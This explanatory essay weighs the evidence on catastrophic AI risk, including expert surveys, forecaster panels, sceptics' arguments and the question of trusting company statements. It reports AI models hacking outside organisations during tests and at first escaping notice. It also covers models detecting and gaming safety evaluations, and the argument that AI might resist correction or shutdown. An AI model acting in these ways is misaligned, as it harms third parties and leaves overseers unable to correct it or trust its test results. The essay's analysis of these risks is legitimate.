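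Hinton's reason for worrying is similar. An AI system given a goal works out smaller goals that help achieve it. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his fear that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Swoboda and colleagues explain why this might happen without any malice. Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system might resist people who tried to correct it. Readers can examine that argument without trusting Hinton or an executive.

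Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the risk, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody knows how to work out a good one, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained that month that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research, and that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Hinton replied in October that he was not making a prediction, only trying to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. Huang is right that the figure isn't a measurement, and Hinton more or less agrees. They disagree about whether the danger is serious, which the figure can't settle.

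Yoshua Bengio chaired the 2026 International AI Safety Report, to which about 100 experts contributed. He has some stake in the subject because he founded a nonprofit that raises money to build safer AI, but he doesn't profit from sales of frontier models. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes the report's finding that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. For that to change, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

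Bengio still thinks denial is no longer reasonable, because "we're starting to see empirical evidence" (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*). The report warns that testing models before release is getting harder because they increasingly detect that researchers are studying them. The think tank BISI's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says this gaming of tests makes the results less reliable. A company could therefore report its test results honestly and still be wrong about its model.

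### What researchers and forecasters expect

Grace and her colleagues asked 1,321 of their respondents how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the average to 16.2%. They asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI. This is only one way AI could cause it, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. Yet 51% of this second group put it above 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the broader question. The gap could be chance, but it is a reminder that these are rough guesses.

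The survey counts against the idea that the industry's publicity created the fear. In 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old and Anthropic did not exist, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI at 5%. The median was still 5% in 2022 and 2023.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the organisation behind this series of surveys focuses on existential risk, and that asking for a probability hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. They surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment or control, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

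This is good evidence that most researchers don't spend their days worrying about extinction. It doesn't contradict a median of 5%, because someone can think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about deepfakes. Both surveys may have missed many people. Only about one in twenty of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey.

Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. At a public event at Harvard, the median audience member chose the range from 40 to 60% when asked a close variant of Grace and her colleagues' question (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). People who go to such events are presumably more worried than most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading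 about the problem may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it.

Professional forecasters have usually been less worried. Grace and her colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records in prediction contests, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts in the study gave 3%. But superforecasters earned their reputations on questions settled within a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

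The most recent figures come from a panel that answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
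|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Most of the panel probably didn't expect the rapid case. In the institute's previous survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert thought that if AI outdid top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs this century, it would do so by 2050. But the panel answered both surveys before the break-ins of July 2026.

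The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and members of the public at 35%. The public's lower estimate is the opposite of what one would expect if company publicity were the main source of the fear.

Agreement is weak evidence when everyone drew on the same sources. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the same extinction question that researchers had answered. Nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%, whereas the middle nine-tenths of the researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written, including earlier surveys, so their agreement is much weaker evidence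 than agreement among 241 independent witnesses. The executives' warnings have a similar weakness. Three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a listener's estimate of the risk from 10% to 47%. But Altman and Musk founded OpenAI together and Amodei worked there, so their warnings are far from independent.

### What the models have done

OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face and the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta are a different kind of evidence because they are events rather than opinions. In Anthropic's case, ABC11 reports, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model hacked into three other organisations during tests. The companies announced these incidents themselves, but the incidents affected outside organisations, so a false story would have been easy to expose.

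The models showed several of the abilities that Axios lists. They acted without instructions to do so, reached real systems and, at OpenAI, escaped notice at first. But ABC11 adds that people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, and the companies regained control afterwards. The incidents therefore don't show what usually happens with the safeguards on, though they are informative if people sometimes run models without them. They show that these models can get past other people's security and will sometimes do so when nobody has asked them to, but not that any model wanted to escape for good.

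A listener could reasonably think such incidents are three times as likely if losing control of AI is a serious danger as they are if it isn't. They would then raise his estimate of the probability of that danger from 10% to 25%, even if he had never heard an executive speak. If he thinks careless testing explains most of the incidents, he might use a ratio of 1.5 instead and reach 14%.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

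Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks catastrophic risks are overstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out his reasoning from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. He expects people to build AI gradually and fix problems as they arise, as they have with earlier technologies. He also expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. He thinks nobody will keep a decisive advantage for long, because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry.

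Koçak and colleagues compare Altman with Yampolskiy, who thinks that controlling superintelligence for ever would be like writing the most complex software in history without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century. The two men agree on what AI can do now, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Those are questions about the technology, so Altman's sincerity has no bearing on them.

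Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They think the risk depends mainly on how much power people give a system, which companies can limit with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and access restrictions. O'Donovan and colleagues think most AI researchers see the technology in much the same way. The July incidents lend some support to both sides. The companies failed to confine their models, but more careful use of ordinary security measures might well have prevented the break-ins.

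Other sceptics point out that a catastrophe needs many things to go wrong in a row. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, as saying that a failure at any point "would negate the apocalypse". If each of the five abilities that Axios lists had an independent 50% chance of appearing, the chance of all five would be about 3%. But the abilities are not independent, since an AI system good at hiding its actions would probably also be good at evading oversight. If the first had a 50% chance and each of the others an 80% chance once the earlier ones had appeared, the chance of all five would be about 20%. A system with all five abilities still might not use them against people.

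A team at RAND, an American research institute, examined how AI could kill everyone. One member wrote in Scientific American that the team had been sceptical of the usual forecasts and started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered to wipe out. The team concluded that killing everyone would be immensely difficult, but couldn't rule it out.

Anyone who discounts the executives' warnings because of their interests has to discount the sceptics' arguments too. Huang sells the chips that train the models, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years before he left to start his own AI company. Yampolskiy argues that researchers whose careers, funding and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that their work may be unsafe. He isn't neutral either, since he has built much of his career on warning about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are well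 known for debunking AI hype and would lose some of that reputation if they changed their minds. Interests like these are a reason to check someone's arguments but not to reject them.

### When a company's word is all there is

The charge matters most when the only evidence is a company's own statement. When Anthropic described the hacking abilities of its unreleased Mythos model, outsiders couldn't try it themselves. Some of the institute's forecasters still treated Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a costly signal that AI had become dangerous enough that governments would soon restrict it. If they came to think that Anthropic had withheld the model partly for publicity, they should become less confident in that forecast.

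A listener can lose a lot of evidence by deciding that a company says whatever suits it. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that an unreleased model is dangerous, and the company then says that it is. If he thinks an honest company would be five times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false, and he trusts the company, his estimate rises to 36%. If he stops trusting the company and cuts the ratio to 1.1, his estimate falls back to 11%. He can't consult Hinton or a survey about the model instead, because only the company's staff have seen it.

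Some of these claims become easier to check. Firms that maintain operating systems can confirm whether the flaws Mythos found are real, and outsiders can test a model once a company releases it. Outsiders may never be able to check other claims. ABC11 reports that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face break-in partly on a model that it was still testing internally and that was "even more capable" than the one it had just released. Nobody outside the company could tell how much more capable it was. Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is also private.

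Anyone who doubts a company's warnings about its unreleased models should be at least as suspicious of its assurances that those models are under control.
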